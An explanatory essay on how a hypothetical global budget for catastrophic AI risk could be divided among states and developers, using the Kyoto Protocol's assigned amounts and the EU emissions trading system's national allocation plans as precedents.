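# Dividing a global AI risk budget: national shares and firm quotas, or direct allocation to developers

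## What a global AI risk budget is and the two ways to divide it

A global AI risk budget is a limit on the total catastrophic risk that all AI developers together may create in a given period. Risk here means the probability that a developer's systems cause some agreed kind of disaster. The idea comes from carbon policy, where a regulator fixes how much carbon dioxide a group of polluters may emit and issues allowances that each permit one unit of emissions. An AI allowance would permit one unit of risk.

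No government has adopted such a budget, so any claim about how one would work is an inference, based mostly on evidence from carbon markets.

There are two obvious ways to divide the total. Under two-level allocation, a global body gives each state a national share, which the state splits into firm quotas for its own developers. The Kyoto Protocol similarly gave states fixed amounts of emissions, and the EU's early national allocation plans then split national totals among industrial installations. Under direct allocation, the global body assigns firm quotas to developers itself, without national shares.

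### A cap on each company is not a cap on the total

Proposed numerical limits on AI risk tend to apply to each company separately. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests that the US government cap the existential risk each company may create, for instance at less than 1 percent a month. Third-party assessors would judge the risk.

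A monthly cap on each company's risk is a weaker guarantee than it looks. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates how monthly risk accumulates. A hazard of 1 percent a month gives a cumulative hazard of 0.12 over a year, so the probability of catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. Gan's model contains a single lab, but the calculation extends easily to several. If six companies each comply with a cap of 1 percent a month by running exactly that risk, and their risks are independent, the cumulative hazard is 0.72 and the chance of at least one catastrophe within the year is about 51 percent. A seventh company at the same cap raises that chance to about 57 percent.

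A budget fixes the total first, so a newcomer can take only allowances that someone else gives up or that the global body has held back. Gan similarly argues that a budget for the cumulative hazard over time would bound the probability of catastrophe directly, whereas a monthly ceiling bounds it only loosely.

Among recent proposals, the closest to a common cap limits computing power rather than risk. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph (2026) proposes that a regulator limit the total computing power available for high-stakes training runs. Developers would obtain tradable permits for it, and those with stronger safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run. The approach is attractive because computing power is much easier to meter than risk, though Christoph concedes that it is not the same thing as harm.

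### Where the idea comes from

An early version of the idea appeared in 2016 on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a long-standing interest in AI. The post, *Risk Contracts*, called the idea crazy but offered some sample rules. It proposed tradable contracts for the risk of global catastrophe, similar to carbon permits for emissions. Anyone could run an experiment that might destroy the world if they held enough risk budget to cover it.

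An agent starts with a small budget, in the example a 5 in 10^12 chance of destroying the world. For each action, it subtracts the probability that the action ends in catastrophe. Before passing some of its budget to another agent who will decide independently, it also subtracts the probability that the recipient will break the terms, and it refuses the transfer if its budget is too small to cover this. The scheme treats any breach as equivalent to destroying the world. It was intended for people, companies, and AI systems that build further AI systems, each handing part of its budget to its successor. In the comments, the author suggested a starting allotment of 10^-15 for every human then alive, which for some seven billion people totals roughly 7 in a million.

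The best short argument I know for a common limit on risk is the author's reply to a commenter who asked why anyone would want a budget when each actor could weigh costs against benefits. The author answered that cost-benefit reasoning breaks down when many actors cannot coordinate, because each may find a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the world reasonable in exchange for a huge private gain.

 Six developers who each reasoned that way would together create a risk of up to 6 in 1,000.

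The budget idea also appears in the risk management literature. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts from a risk tolerance, defined as the aggregate level of risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. Regulators should ideally set this tolerance, as the US aviation regulator does when it limits catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours. A developer can then treat the tolerance as a budget and divide it among different capabilities. A developer that wants to improve coding ability, for example, might reserve a larger part of its budget for the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks.

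The definition sets one tolerance for society, covering AI systems in general, but the developer in the illustration uses it as though no other developer were drawing on it. If six developers each use the whole tolerance, society may end up with six times the risk it agreed to. A global budget would add the missing step of dividing the tolerance among developers.

The same accounting also works for a single AI system. *CENTRY* (2026), a framework for monitoring such a system's risk, sets separate limits for the system's datasets, hardware and models, and these limits add up to its total budget.

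### The constraints, and an example

Write rᵢⱼ for the risk that developer j in state i creates in a year, qᵢ for the national share of state i, and B for the global budget. Two-level allocation imposes two constraints:

Σⱼ rᵢⱼ ≤ qᵢ for every state i

Σᵢ qᵢ ≤ B

In words, the developers in each state must together stay within that state's share, and the shares must together stay within the budget. Adding up the first line over all states and applying the second gives

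Σᵢ Σⱼ rᵢⱼ ≤ B

which is the global limit. Direct allocation keeps only this last line. The global body picks firm quotas that sum to at most B, and it makes no difference to the arithmetic which state a developer sits in.

A hypothetical example makes this easier to follow. Let one unit be a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a defined catastrophe, and let B be 100 units, or 1 in 10,000 a year. For the catastrophe one could borrow a definition from American state law. As *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act both draw the line at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than one billion dollars in damage. Three states have developers:

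| State | National share | Firm quotas |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 25 (X1), 15 (X2), 10 (X3) |
| Y | 35 | 20 (Y1), 15 (Y2) |
| Z | 15 | 15 (Z1) |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

These numbers only illustrate the arithmetic. A company at the AI Futures Project's example cap of 1 percent a month would use 10,000 units every month, 100 times the world's annual budget in this example.

Both methods can produce this table, but they differ in what can change afterwards. Suppose Y2 turns out to need only 10 units and X1 could use 5 more. Under direct allocation, the global body moves the 5 units and the total is still 100. Under two-level allocation, the same move would put X at 55, which exceeds its share unless Y agrees to transfer part of its own. Two-level allocation is therefore stricter on paper, because any set of risks that satisfies it also satisfies the global limit, but not vice versa.

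It also requires the global body to set only three numbers instead of six. But the global body can verify that its own constraint is met and still miss the target. If X lets its developers create 60 units of risk, the national shares still add up to 100, but the total risk is now 110.

The transfer rule in *Risk Contracts* was an attempt to deduct units for this danger in advance. The rule is sound in principle, because handing a quota to someone else creates a risk of its own, which neither constraint counts. Two-level allocation has two such handovers, while direct allocation has one. But states could not apply the rule literally. If X saw a 1 percent chance that one of its developers would overstep, it would owe 10,000 units out of a share of 50.

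### Why the risks can be added

Adding the developers' separate probabilities of catastrophe cannot understate the total risk, even though catastrophes at different developers may well be connected. A flaw in a widely used training method, for example, could cause failures at several companies at once. The sum is still an upper limit because of the union bound, a simple result in probability theory: the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. If two of the events can happen together, the sum counts that overlap twice, so it can overstate the chance of catastrophe.

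In the example, with every developer using its full quota:

- If no two catastrophes can happen in the same year, the chance of at least one is exactly 100 units.
- If the six risks are independent, it is about 99.996 units.
- If the risks overlap as much as possible, so that the other five developers have a catastrophe only in years when X1 does, it is 25 units.

So any error from correlation makes the budget too strict. For a safety limit, that is better than being too loose, but it can hold developers back unnecessarily. In the last situation, the budget would restrict them as if the risk were 100 units when it was really 25.

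One commenter on the LessWrong post objected to adding risks together, using Russian roulette as an example. If a player spins a six-chambered revolver before each of seven pulls, addition gives a risk of 7/6, which is impossible for a probability, while the true chance of death is about 72 percent. The author replied that the difference is negligible when the probabilities are small. That is true for a budget of 1 in 10,000, but not for a danger as large as the one Gan models, a 75 percent chance of catastrophe over a period of very fast AI development. The cumulative hazard there is about 1.39, so the exponential formula is needed.

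Regulators have added risks in this way. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how the US rules for rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast overpressure. The industry later switched to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, close to the old limits' sum of 90 in a million.

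A budget could also count expected harm, which is the probability of each harmful event multiplied by its size, summed over all events. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* favours this measure for risks of misuse. Expected harms add exactly even when the events are correlated, provided the harms themselves add. But a developer could then trade many small accidents against one enormous one, which a budget for a single defined catastrophe does not allow.

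### When one developer raises another's risk

The union bound takes the separate probabilities as given, so it does not correct errors in them. They will be wrong if assessors score each developer as though the others did not exist.

Suppose X1 releases a much stronger model, and Y1, afraid of falling behind, cuts its testing short. Y1's true risk rises from 20 units to 40. If the assessors scored Y1 before the release and do not return, the recorded total stays at 100 while the true total is 120. The release may not raise X1's own score. This is awkward under two-level allocation because the extra risk falls on Y's share, and Y has no authority over X1. A global body that dealt with developers directly could, at least in principle, count that risk against X1's allocation.

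Koessler and colleagues encounter this problem when they consider how to measure risk. For dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, they would usually measure marginal risk, meaning the increase an AI system causes over some baseline. But it is unclear whether the baseline should include competitors' systems. If it should, they warn, each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

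Adding up marginal risks can also understate the total. Suppose Y2 and Z1 release equally capable models, and an attacker could use either one to carry out the same attack, with a probability of 15 units. Each developer can argue that without its model, the attacker would have used the other's. Measured against a baseline that includes the other model, each adds no risk, so the recorded total for the two is zero even though the chance of the attack is 15 units. The total also omits risk if a catastrophe requires two developers' systems acting together and the assessors attribute it to neither. Counting the full risk against both developers would overcount it, but the total would still be an upper bound on the actual risk.

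Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, describe a more gradual version of this. Developers measure themselves against different and shifting baselines, including their own previous models and their competitors' current ones, so the absolute level of risk can rise undetected. The paper lists the accumulation of risk across the whole ecosystem as an open problem. For a global budget, it is close to the central problem, because accumulated risk is what the budget has to count.

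### Can anyone measure it, and does it renew itself?

Commenters on the LessWrong proposal immediately raised the most obvious objection, which is that the probability of destroying the world is hard to measure and does not rise roughly linearly with what any one actor does. Carbon dioxide is easy to measure, and its effects are roughly linear from the point of view of any one emitter. The problem is worst when the probabilities are as small as one in a trillion and when the danger comes from conflict, since it is unclear, for example, whether threatening an opponent makes the end of the world more or less likely.

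The author replied that upper bounds are enough. If an extra module that checks an AI's source code cuts the chance of an error by a known factor, the budget determines how many such modules the designer needs. Rocket engineers use duplicate components in a similar way. Another commenter disagreed and cited Long-Term Capital Management, the hedge fund that collapsed in 1998 although its models showed little risk. The commenter argued that people who measure risk with a model take less of the risk it covers and more of the risk it leaves out. The author granted that models have blind spots but thought any calculation was better than treating a non-zero risk of extinction as taboo.

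The reply about upper bounds is logically correct. If every developer's true risk is below its certified bound, and the bounds add up to no more than B, then the total risk is also below B. Sceptics doubt that anyone can certify such a bound for an AI system, and so far they have the stronger case. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues considered AI risk estimates too unreliable to be the sole basis of a decision, because there is so little data from past incidents. The example's unit of one in a million is far coarser than one in a trillion, but it is still much finer than anything assessors can now defend. A budget needs both a way to score risk in practice and a way to divide it, but these are separate problems.

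The other objection was that the budget renews itself. Someone who takes a small risk on Friday and is alive on Saturday has lost nothing and still has a whole future to risk, so Friday's risk should not be permanently subtracted. The author disagreed, arguing that the budget should fall by the best estimate of the risk taken, whether or not the disaster happened.

The two sides are answering different questions. A survivor deciding what to do next can ignore past risks, but a planner who wants to limit the chance of catastrophe over a whole period has to count every risk in advance, including those that will turn out to cause no harm. A global budget is meant for this kind of planning. A yearly budget renews anyway, with another 100 units each January in the example, so the long-run limit depends on the number of years. Fifty years at the full budget allow a total risk of up to 5,000 units,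 or 1 in 200, and whoever sets B should also consider that total.

A yearly budget also needs a rule for risks that outlast the year. Carbon accounting can record a tonne when it is emitted, but an AI model released in one year may contribute to a disaster several years later. Koessler and colleagues note that a twelve-month window could miss a biological weapon that takes longer to develop. Gan's model partly addresses this problem by using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between step hazard and state hazard. Step hazard comes from advancing to a more capable system, and a developer would use allowances for it once. State hazard comes from having a system of a given capability in the world, and accrues each month the system remains in use. A developer that trained nothing new would therefore still use up allowances each year for the models it was already running.

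## Dividing the total among states: the Kyoto Protocol's assigned amounts

The Kyoto Protocol carried out the first step of two-level allocation. Governments adopted it in December 1997, and it limited the greenhouse gas emissions of 38 industrialised countries for a first commitment period from 2008 to 2012. Each country received an assigned amount, the total it could emit over those five years. Countries could trade parts of their amounts in units of one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the quantity of another gas with the same warming effect. Each government decided how to keep its factories, farms and drivers within its amount.

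### How the formula works

The Centre for International Law's *1997 Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997) reproduces the treaty, whose Article 3(7) sets the assigned amount with one multiplication:

assigned amount = Annex B percentage × base-year emissions × 5

Annex B is a table at the end of the treaty that lists a percentage for each country. The base year is 1990 for most countries, and the 5 is the number of years in the period.

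Take Canada, whose percentage was 94, meaning a cut of 6 percent. The secretariat of the UN climate convention, the UNFCCC, lists its base-year emissions as 593,998,462 tonnes, a figure that expert reviewers had checked. Canada's assigned amount was therefore

593,998,462 × 0.94 × 5 ≈ 2,791,792,771 tonnes

or about 558 million tonnes a year.

The percentages ranged from 92 for most European countries to 110 for Iceland. The United States had 93, Japan 94 and Australia 108. The treaty contains no rule for deriving them, because negotiators settled them by bargaining.

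The base year left some room for bargaining too. Former communist countries could choose a year before 1990, when their industries were still running at full capacity. Poland and Bulgaria chose 1988, Slovenia 1986 and Hungary the years 1985 to 1987. These choices mattered because the formula multiplies base-year emissions. A country with a 92 percent target gained 4.6 tonnes of assigned amount for every extra tonne in its base year.

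The Kyoto Protocol set a binding limit for each country, and the cap on the group was the sum of those limits. In the notation of the AI example, B was the sum of the qᵢ. Article 3(1) mentions the aim of cutting the group's emissions by at least 5 percent, but the countries' limits were not calculated by dividing up that total. This made generous limits easy to grant, because a higher percentage for Russia raised the total and took nothing away from Japan. The other countries could not easily correct a generous limit later, because Article 21 allowed changes to Annex B only with the written consent of the country concerned.

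### How the EU redistributed its share

Article 4 allowed countries to pool their amounts. The 15 states then in the EU each had a target of 92 percent of base-year emissions in Annex B, but in June 1998 they agreed on very different targets among themselves. UNFCCC's *Agreement between the European Community and its Member States* (2002) contains the full list. Germany had to cut its emissions by 21 percent and Luxembourg by 28 percent, while France could keep its emissions at the base-year level and Portugal could increase them by 27 percent. The ministers explained the differences by expected economic growth, the energy mix and the structure of each country's industry.

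None of this changed the EU's combined limit. Applied to the base-year figures, the 15 states' targets add up to about 3.92 billion tonnes a year, which is also 92 percent of the EU's base-year total. If the EU stayed within its limit, all 15 states complied, even if one had missed its own target. If the EU exceeded the limit, each state became responsible for its own target.

The ministers had agreed on percentages before anyone had settled how many tonnes these represented, which led to an argument. According to CORDIS, an EU information service, the EU could approve ratification in March 2002 only after Denmark agreed to postpone the argument over the table until 2006, when the percentages would be converted into fixed quantities.

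Germany's target was the most important one for the pool. Its 21 percent cut came to about 259 million tonnes a year, more than twice the increases that Greece, Ireland, Portugal, Spain and Sweden obtained together. But the target was easier to meet than it looks. According to Böhringer, Hoffmann and Manrique de Lara Peñate in *The Efficiency Costs of Separating Carbon Markets*, Germany had to cut only 8.7 percent from its projected 2005 carbon dioxide emissions, compared with 10.6 percent for the EU-15 as a whole. They attribute most of the earlier fall to "wall-fall profits", meaning the decline of East Germany's heavy industry after reunification, together with more efficient energy plants. The pool in effect shared part of that reduction among the other members.

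The table applies the same formula to six countries, using the UNFCCC base-year figures and, for Germany and Portugal, the EU's internal targets. All quantities are in millions of tonnes.

| Country | Base-year emissions | Percentage | Assigned amount, 2008 to 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 594 | 94 | 2,792 |
| Germany | 1,232 | 79 | 4,868 |
| Portugal | 60 | 127 | 382 |
| Australia | 548 | 108 | 2,958 |
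| Russia | 3,323 | 100 | 16,617 |
| Ukraine | 921 | 100 | 4,604 |

EU governments later passed part of these totals on to industrial firms through national allocation plans.

### Hot air

Russia and Ukraine only had to keep their emissions at the 1990 level. Their economies had collapsed along with the Soviet Union, so their emissions had fallen far below that level. Ukraine could emit 4.6 billion tonnes over the five years but emitted only about 2 billion, according to Carbon Pulse's *Ukraine in non-compliance with Kyoto Protocol*. Critics called the surplus "hot air" because it reflected no effort to reduce emissions.

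Estimates of the surplus are fairly close. Carbon Market Watch's *Point Carbon Study on the Carry-Over of AAUs from CP1 to CP2* reports that in 2012 the market analysts Point Carbon calculated a net surplus of 13.1 billion units for the whole period. AAUs, or assigned amount units, are the units in which countries held their assigned amounts. Carbon Market Watch's *Doha on AAUs* lists the main holders: Russia with 5.8 billion, Ukraine with 2.6 billion, Poland with 0.8 billion, Romania with 0.7 billion, and Britain and Germany with 0.5 billion each. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, used the final emissions data and put hot air at 2.2 billion tonnes a year, or 11 billion over the period. Their figure is probably lower because it covers only this windfall, whereas Point Carbon's includes unused units of every kind.

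A surplus does direct harm only when it is sold. If Ukraine sells a spare unit to Japan, Japan can emit one more tonne, and Ukraine does not have to emit one less. Both countries remain within their limits, but the atmosphere receives an extra tonne.

Relatively few of the Russian and Ukrainian units left their national registries. UNFCCC records show that Russia's registry still held 16.36 billion of its 16.62 billion units at the end of 2014, a net loss of under 2 percent, and that Ukraine's held 4.03 billion at the end of 2013, about 13 percent fewer than it had received. There were hardly any buyers. Point Carbon (2012) estimated demand at only 11.5 million units, less than a thousandth of the surplus.

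Under Article 3(13), a country that emitted less than its assigned amount could also save its unused units, adding all of them to its amount for later periods. At the 2012 climate conference in Doha, the former Soviet countries insisted on keeping their surplus. But Russia refused a target for the second period, from 2013 to 2020, and countries without a target could not trade. Point Carbon calculated that this removed Russia's 5.8 billion units and left at most 7.3 billion to carry forward. The Protocol had no later period in which countries could use the units that remained after 2020. The European Commission (2023) reported that no third period was planned and that the EU would therefore not ask to carry over any units.

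So the surplus caused less extra pollution than its size suggests, but it does make Kyoto's results look better. Shishlov and colleagues found that the participating countries together emitted 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their targets allowed, and hot air accounts for nearly all of that margin. If the United States and Canada had taken part, the margin would have been 1 billion tonnes a year smaller. Removing the hot air or including those two countries would still have left the group within its combined limit. Doing both would have put it over, if the effects simply add up, although governments with less slack might have cut their emissions further.

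### Surplus from collapse and surplus from bargaining

Even an honest formula can produce a surplus when a country's economy collapses, because the country receives units based on its past emissions and no longer needs them once its industry fails. A bargained surplus, by contrast, exists because a country persuaded the others to accept a looser rule.

Australia is the clearest case of bargaining. Its target of 108 percent allowed it about 44 million tonnes a year above its 1990 emissions. Article 3(7) also allowed countries where land-use change was a net source of emissions in 1990 to include those emissions in their base year. Australia had cleared a lot of forest in 1990, so its base was high, and any later decline in clearing left more units for its power stations and cars. Climate Analytics (2020), a climate research institute, attributed some or all of Australia's recorded "overachievement"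 to this deforestation and a portion to the unambitious targets. It argued that rewarding Australia in 2030 for this overachievement would be perverse.

Russia is only partly the opposite case, though people usually treat it as one. The Soviet economy collapsed in the early 1990s, and the fall in emissions was already obvious when negotiators set Russia's percentage in 1997. The collapse explains why Russia's emissions were low, but not why its assigned amount stayed high. Carbon Market Watch, a campaign group with a clear position on the matter, blames the weak targets that the former Soviet countries chose, and the timing supports that view.

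Germany also had a region whose heavy industry had collapsed, but its EU partners knew this, and Germany accepted a cut of 21 percent. In the Point Carbon estimate, Germany's surplus is about a tenth of its assigned amount, compared with about a third for Russia and more than half for Ukraine.

The other countries probably accepted such generous terms partly because they needed signatures. Under Article 25, the treaty could take effect only once it had been ratified by industrialised countries responsible for at least 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990, so a large emitter that stayed out could seriously threaten its entry into force. A later base year would have removed much of the Russian surplus, but not Australia's extra 8 percent.

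### The safeguards

Kyoto's checks began with measurement. Articles 5, 7 and 8 required every industrialised country to have a national system for estimating its emissions at least a year before the commitment period began. The countries had to use common methods and submit an inventory every year. Teams of outside experts reviewed the inventories, and their reports went to all parties. If a country departed from the agreed methods, its figures had to be adjusted. Any revision to the methods applied only to commitment periods agreed after it, so countries could not change the methods partway through a period.

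At the end, reviewers compared each country's total emissions with the units in its retirement account, where a country places the units it uses to cover its emissions. Countries could still buy units to close a gap during a final "true-up" period, which ended on 18 November 2015 (UNFCCC, 2015). Ukraine missed this deadline even though it held about twice as many units as it needed. Carbon Pulse reported that it only had to move half of them into its retirement account.

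A second safeguard, the commitment period reserve, was meant to prevent overselling. Without it, a government could have sold most of its units and then failed to cover its own emissions. The Marrakesh Accords, the detailed rules the parties agreed in 2001, therefore required each country to keep a minimum number of units in its registry. The minimum was 90 percent of its assigned amount or five times the emissions in its most recently reviewed inventory, whichever was lower.

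For Canada, whose emissions were above its target, the first figure was lower, so it had to keep about 2.5 billion units and could sell no more than 0.28 billion. For Ukraine, the second figure was lower, at roughly 2 billion units, so it could sell the other 2.6 billion. The reserve was a sensible protection against overselling, but it hardly restricted sales of hot air.

The third safeguard was a compliance committee. A country that exceeded its amount lost the right to sell units and had to make up the excess in the next period with a 30 percent penalty, so an excess of 10 tonnes meant a deduction of 13 tonnes. This safeguard was weaker than it sounds, because Article 18 required a treaty amendment for any procedure with binding consequences, but the parties created the committee by an ordinary decision. The penalty also came out of a future assigned amount, so a country could largely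 avoid it by refusing a target for the next period.

All three safeguards tested whether a country stayed within its assigned amount, so they could not catch Kyoto's biggest mistake, which was assigning amounts that were too large.

### Canada's withdrawal

Canada avoided the final compliance assessment by leaving the Protocol, which it had ratified in 2002. Article 27 allowed a country to give notice of withdrawal once three years had passed since the treaty took effect for that country, and the withdrawal took effect a year after the notice. Canada gave notice in late 2011, so its membership ended in December 2012, in the last weeks of the commitment period.

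Point Carbon notes that the withdrawal left Canada without an assigned amount. The withdrawal also removed Canada's emissions from the accounts. Excluding Canada raises the estimated net surplus of the remaining countries, which means Canada had been heading for a shortfall and its departure made the treaty's overall record look better.

Shishlov and colleagues found that only nine of the 36 countries that fully participated emitted more than their assigned amounts, and that all 36 complied once trading was included. That is a good record, but it leaves out the United States, which never ratified the treaty, and Canada, which withdrew. If countries can leave a limit at one year's notice, it mostly binds those that expect to meet it anyway.

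The same would be true of an AI budget. If state Y in the earlier example withdrew with its two developers, states X and Z could stay within their combined 65 units and pass every check. But Y's developers would have no limit, so the world's total risk would have none either.

### What carries over to AI

Kyoto suggests that an AI treaty could fix the sum before anyone considers individual firms. Annex B lists 38 countries and the European Community, but no companies. States X, Y and Z could likewise agree on their national shares without naming a developer. Such a treaty could improve on Kyoto by fixing B before the national shares. Every extra unit for X would then have to come from Y or Z, which would have a reason to object. They could still agree to raise B for everyone, which is roughly what happened at Kyoto.

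Kyoto's timetable would be harder to copy because AI systems change much faster than national economies. Negotiators set the percentages in 1997, expert reviewers settled most of the base-year figures in reports from 2007, and UNFCCC's *Final Compilation and Accounting Report* (2016) shows that the final accounts appeared in August 2016, with Ukraine's a year later. For AI, shares based on a developer's position ten years earlier would probably mean very little.

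The biggest difference between Kyoto and an AI risk budget is that Kyoto had measured emissions. Canada's figure of 593,998,462 tonnes is more precise than anyone's knowledge of Canadian emissions, but it came from methods that all parties had accepted and outsiders had checked. AI risk has no such inventory, so a formula like the one in Article 3(7) would have no reliable baseline to multiply.

States could avoid that problem at first by agreeing on shares of a fixed total, which requires no base year, but they would face it again when they tried to check the result. Analysts could calculate Ukraine's surplus by subtracting its emissions of 2 billion tonnes from its assigned amount of 4.6 billion. If X received 50 units and its developers were creating only 20 units of risk, X would have 30 units of hot air, but at present nobody could calculate that surplus.

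## From national totals to firm quotas: the EU's national allocation plans

EU governments passed part of their Kyoto obligations on to heavy industry through the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), a carbon market that opened in January 2005 and covered about 11,000 power stations and factories. Each year, a plant's operator had to hand in one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide the plant had emitted. Operators could buy extra allowances or sell spare ones.

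*Directive 2003/87/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2003) set the rules for this market but let each member state decide how many allowances to issue. States did this in national allocation plans, which are the main precedent for the second level of two-level allocation.

### What the Directive required

Article 9 of the Directive required each state to write a plan giving the total number of allowances it intended to issue for 2005 to 2007 and how it would distribute them. Under Article 10, states had to allocate at least 95 percent of the allowances free of charge. Article 11 left the final decision on both the total and its distribution to the state. Weishaar (2007), in *CO2 emission allowance allocation mechanisms, allocative efficiency and the environment*, treats setting the quantity and allocating it as separate layers of an emissions trading system, but the Directive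 had each government do both in the same document.

A government typically went through these steps:

1. It projected the emissions of the covered plants and of the rest of the economy.
2. It chose a total for the covered plants that fitted its Kyoto target.
3. It divided this total among industries such as steel and cement. Some states skipped this step. Britain's draft plan included it, according to Hansard (2004), the record of the British Parliament, but Germany's plan did not.
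4. It calculated each plant's portion and published the full list.
5. It decided how new plants would get allowances, often by holding back a reserve.
6. It took comments from the public and sent the plan to the European Commission and the other states, with a deadline of 31 March 2004.

The Commission then had three months to reject the plan or any part of it. Many governments submitted their plans late. By 25 June 2004, the Commission had received 16 plans, and only eight were complete enough to assess (European Commission, 2004).

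Annex III of the Directive, *Criteria for National Allocation Plans*, listed eleven criteria for the plans until the EU deleted the annex in 2009. The European Commission's *Guidance to assist Member States in the implementation of the criteria* (2004) explained how to apply them. The total had to lie on a path towards the state's Kyoto target and could not exceed what the covered plants were likely to need. A state could also reward firms that had cut their emissions early, or help industries that faced foreign competition, but only by moving allowances between plants or industries, not by raising the total. This rule was sensible, because otherwise every special case would have added to the total. But the total still depended heavily on a forecast, which the government usually made.

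### The cap was whatever the plans added up to

The Directive contained no EU-wide number for 2005 to 2007. If Tᵢ is the total that state i chose, the limit on all covered plants was simply

cap = T₁ + T₂ + … + T₂₅

Kyoto's overall limit was also a sum of national limits, but the countries had agreed on all of them together. Under the Directive, each government set its own total while others were still working on theirs. If Germany issued 10 million more allowances, no other state had to issue fewer, so the EU-wide cap rose by 10 million. Article 12 required every state to accept the others' allowances, so a Spanish power station could use the extra German ones. The main restraint was the Commission's power to reject a plan.

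In July 2004 the Commission warned that the Directive would bring little or no environmental benefit if states issued more allowances than the covered plants were likely to need for their emissions.

The market also opened before anyone knew the cap. Schleich and Betz (2005), in *Incentives for energy efficiency and innovation in the European Emission Trading System*, note that in mid-March 2005 the Commission had not yet approved the Greek, Italian and Czech plans, and that Britain was still discussing changes to its plan.

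An AI treaty that copied this design would have no real global budget. In the earlier example, state X exceeded its national share of 50 by 10 units. Under the Directive's approach, it would write 60 into its plan, the global budget would rise from 100 to 110, and every state would be in compliance. This is an inference from the arithmetic.

### Germany's plan, from the total to a single plant

The German Federal Ministry for the Environment's *National Allocation Plan for the Federal Republic of Germany 2005-2007* (2004) is a good example because it shows nearly every step of the calculation. Its "macroplan" sets the totals, and its "microplan" divides them among plants.

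The macroplan starts from base-year emissions of 1,218 million tonnes, slightly below the 1,232 million that expert reviewers later settled on. Germany's 21 percent cut left 962 million tonnes a year for 2008 to 2012. Emissions had recently averaged about 990 million, and the ministry chose 982 million as a halfway stage for 2005 to 2007. It then narrowed this down to the covered plants:

| Annual budget, 2005 to 2007 | Million tonnes |
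|---|---|
| All six greenhouse gases, whole economy | 982 |
| Less the five gases other than carbon dioxide | −123 |
| Carbon dioxide, whole economy | 859 |
| Less transport, households, trade and services | −356 |
| Energy and industry | 503 |
| Plants covered by the market | 499 |

The last line comes from a survey of about 2,400 plants, which had emitted an average of 501 million tonnes a year in 2000 to 2002. Energy and industry as a whole had emitted 505 million and now had a budget of 503 million, so the ministry reduced the plants' total in the same proportion:

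501 × 503 / 505 ≈ 499

The Commission's guidance suggested a slightly different calculation, which multiplies the covered plants' share of all emissions by the national limit. With Germany's figures and its chosen path, this gives (501 / 990) × 982, or about 497 million tonnes, which is close to the German total.

So far the plants as a group faced a cut of only 0.4 percent. The microplan turned this into a larger cut for most of them, because some emissions got special treatment. The ministry exempted 61 million tonnes of process emissions, which come from chemical reactions other than burning fuel, and about 100 million tonnes from plants that had already modernised. It also set aside 3 million tonnes a year for new plants, 1.5 million to compensate for the closure of two nuclear power stations, and 1.5 million for plants that produce heat and electricity together. The remaining plants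 had to absorb the difference through a "compliance factor":

(499 − 61 − 100 − 3 − 1.5 − 1.5) / (501 − 61 − 100) = 332 / 340 ≈ 0.9765

An ordinary plant that had emitted 1 million tonnes a year would therefore receive 976,500 allowances a year, or 2,929,500 for the whole period. A modernised plant of the same size would receive the full 3 million. A steelworks with 600,000 tonnes of process emissions and 400,000 tonnes from fuel would receive 990,600 a year, because the factor applied only to fuel emissions. The German law implementing the plan later set a slightly lower factor, 0.9709.

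*EU Commission gives final approves of national allocation procedure* (2005), from the German Emissions Trading Authority (DEHSt), reports that the Commission approved the list of plants on 10 March 2005. This was the last step before DEHSt could begin issuing the first third of the allowances, and it came ten days after the Directive's deadline for issuing them.

### Who makes room for extra allowances

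Each state's Kyoto limit covered its whole economy, but the market covered only carbon dioxide from large combustion plants, oil refineries, coke ovens, and the production of metals, cement, glass, ceramics, pulp and paper. In Germany, the covered plants had about half of the national budget.

For the Kyoto years, a state therefore had to satisfy a condition of roughly this form:

allowances for covered plants + all other emissions ≤ Kyoto limit + purchased credits

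The European Commission called the division of this effort a zero-sum exercise. If Germany gave its plants another 10 million tonnes a year, it had to find 10 million tonnes of reductions elsewhere. That was a large amount, given that the ministry expected all its home heating measures since 1998 to save about 12 million tonnes a year by 2008 to 2012, and its transport measures about 13 million.

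In economic terms, the best division makes cutting another tonne cost the same inside and outside the market. Schleich and Betz found that only a few states, such as Ireland, tried to calculate this division. Most relied on forecasts of what their existing or planned policies would achieve.

A government could also use taxpayers' money to cover the gap by buying credits from abroad. Schleich, Betz and Rogge (2007), in *EU Emission Trading*, counted eleven western European governments that planned to buy credits for about 109 million tonnes a year from 2008 to 2012, equal to 7.3 percent of their assigned amounts. Spain planned to buy about 32 million a year, the Netherlands 20 million and Italy 19 million. The Commission wanted evidence that these plans were serious, such as progress on the necessary laws.

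This trade-off was much weaker in the first trading period, because the Kyoto limits did not apply until 2008. For 2005 to 2007, states only had to be on a path towards them, and the guidance did not require steady progress. Almost every state also prohibited firms from saving first-period allowances for later use. Germany did so to protect its Kyoto target, since saved allowances would have permitted extra emissions from 2008 to 2012. But the ban also made it less risky for a government to issue too many allowances in 2005, because the unused ones would expire before they could count against its Kyoto limit.

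### What would sit outside an AI firm quota?

A national share of AI risk might similarly cover more than the firms with quotas, most obviously military and government laboratories. This is an inference, since no AI treaty has set such a boundary, but there is a small precedent in carbon accounting. Germany's plan counted emissions from military units under trade and services, which were part of the national total but mostly outside the emissions market.

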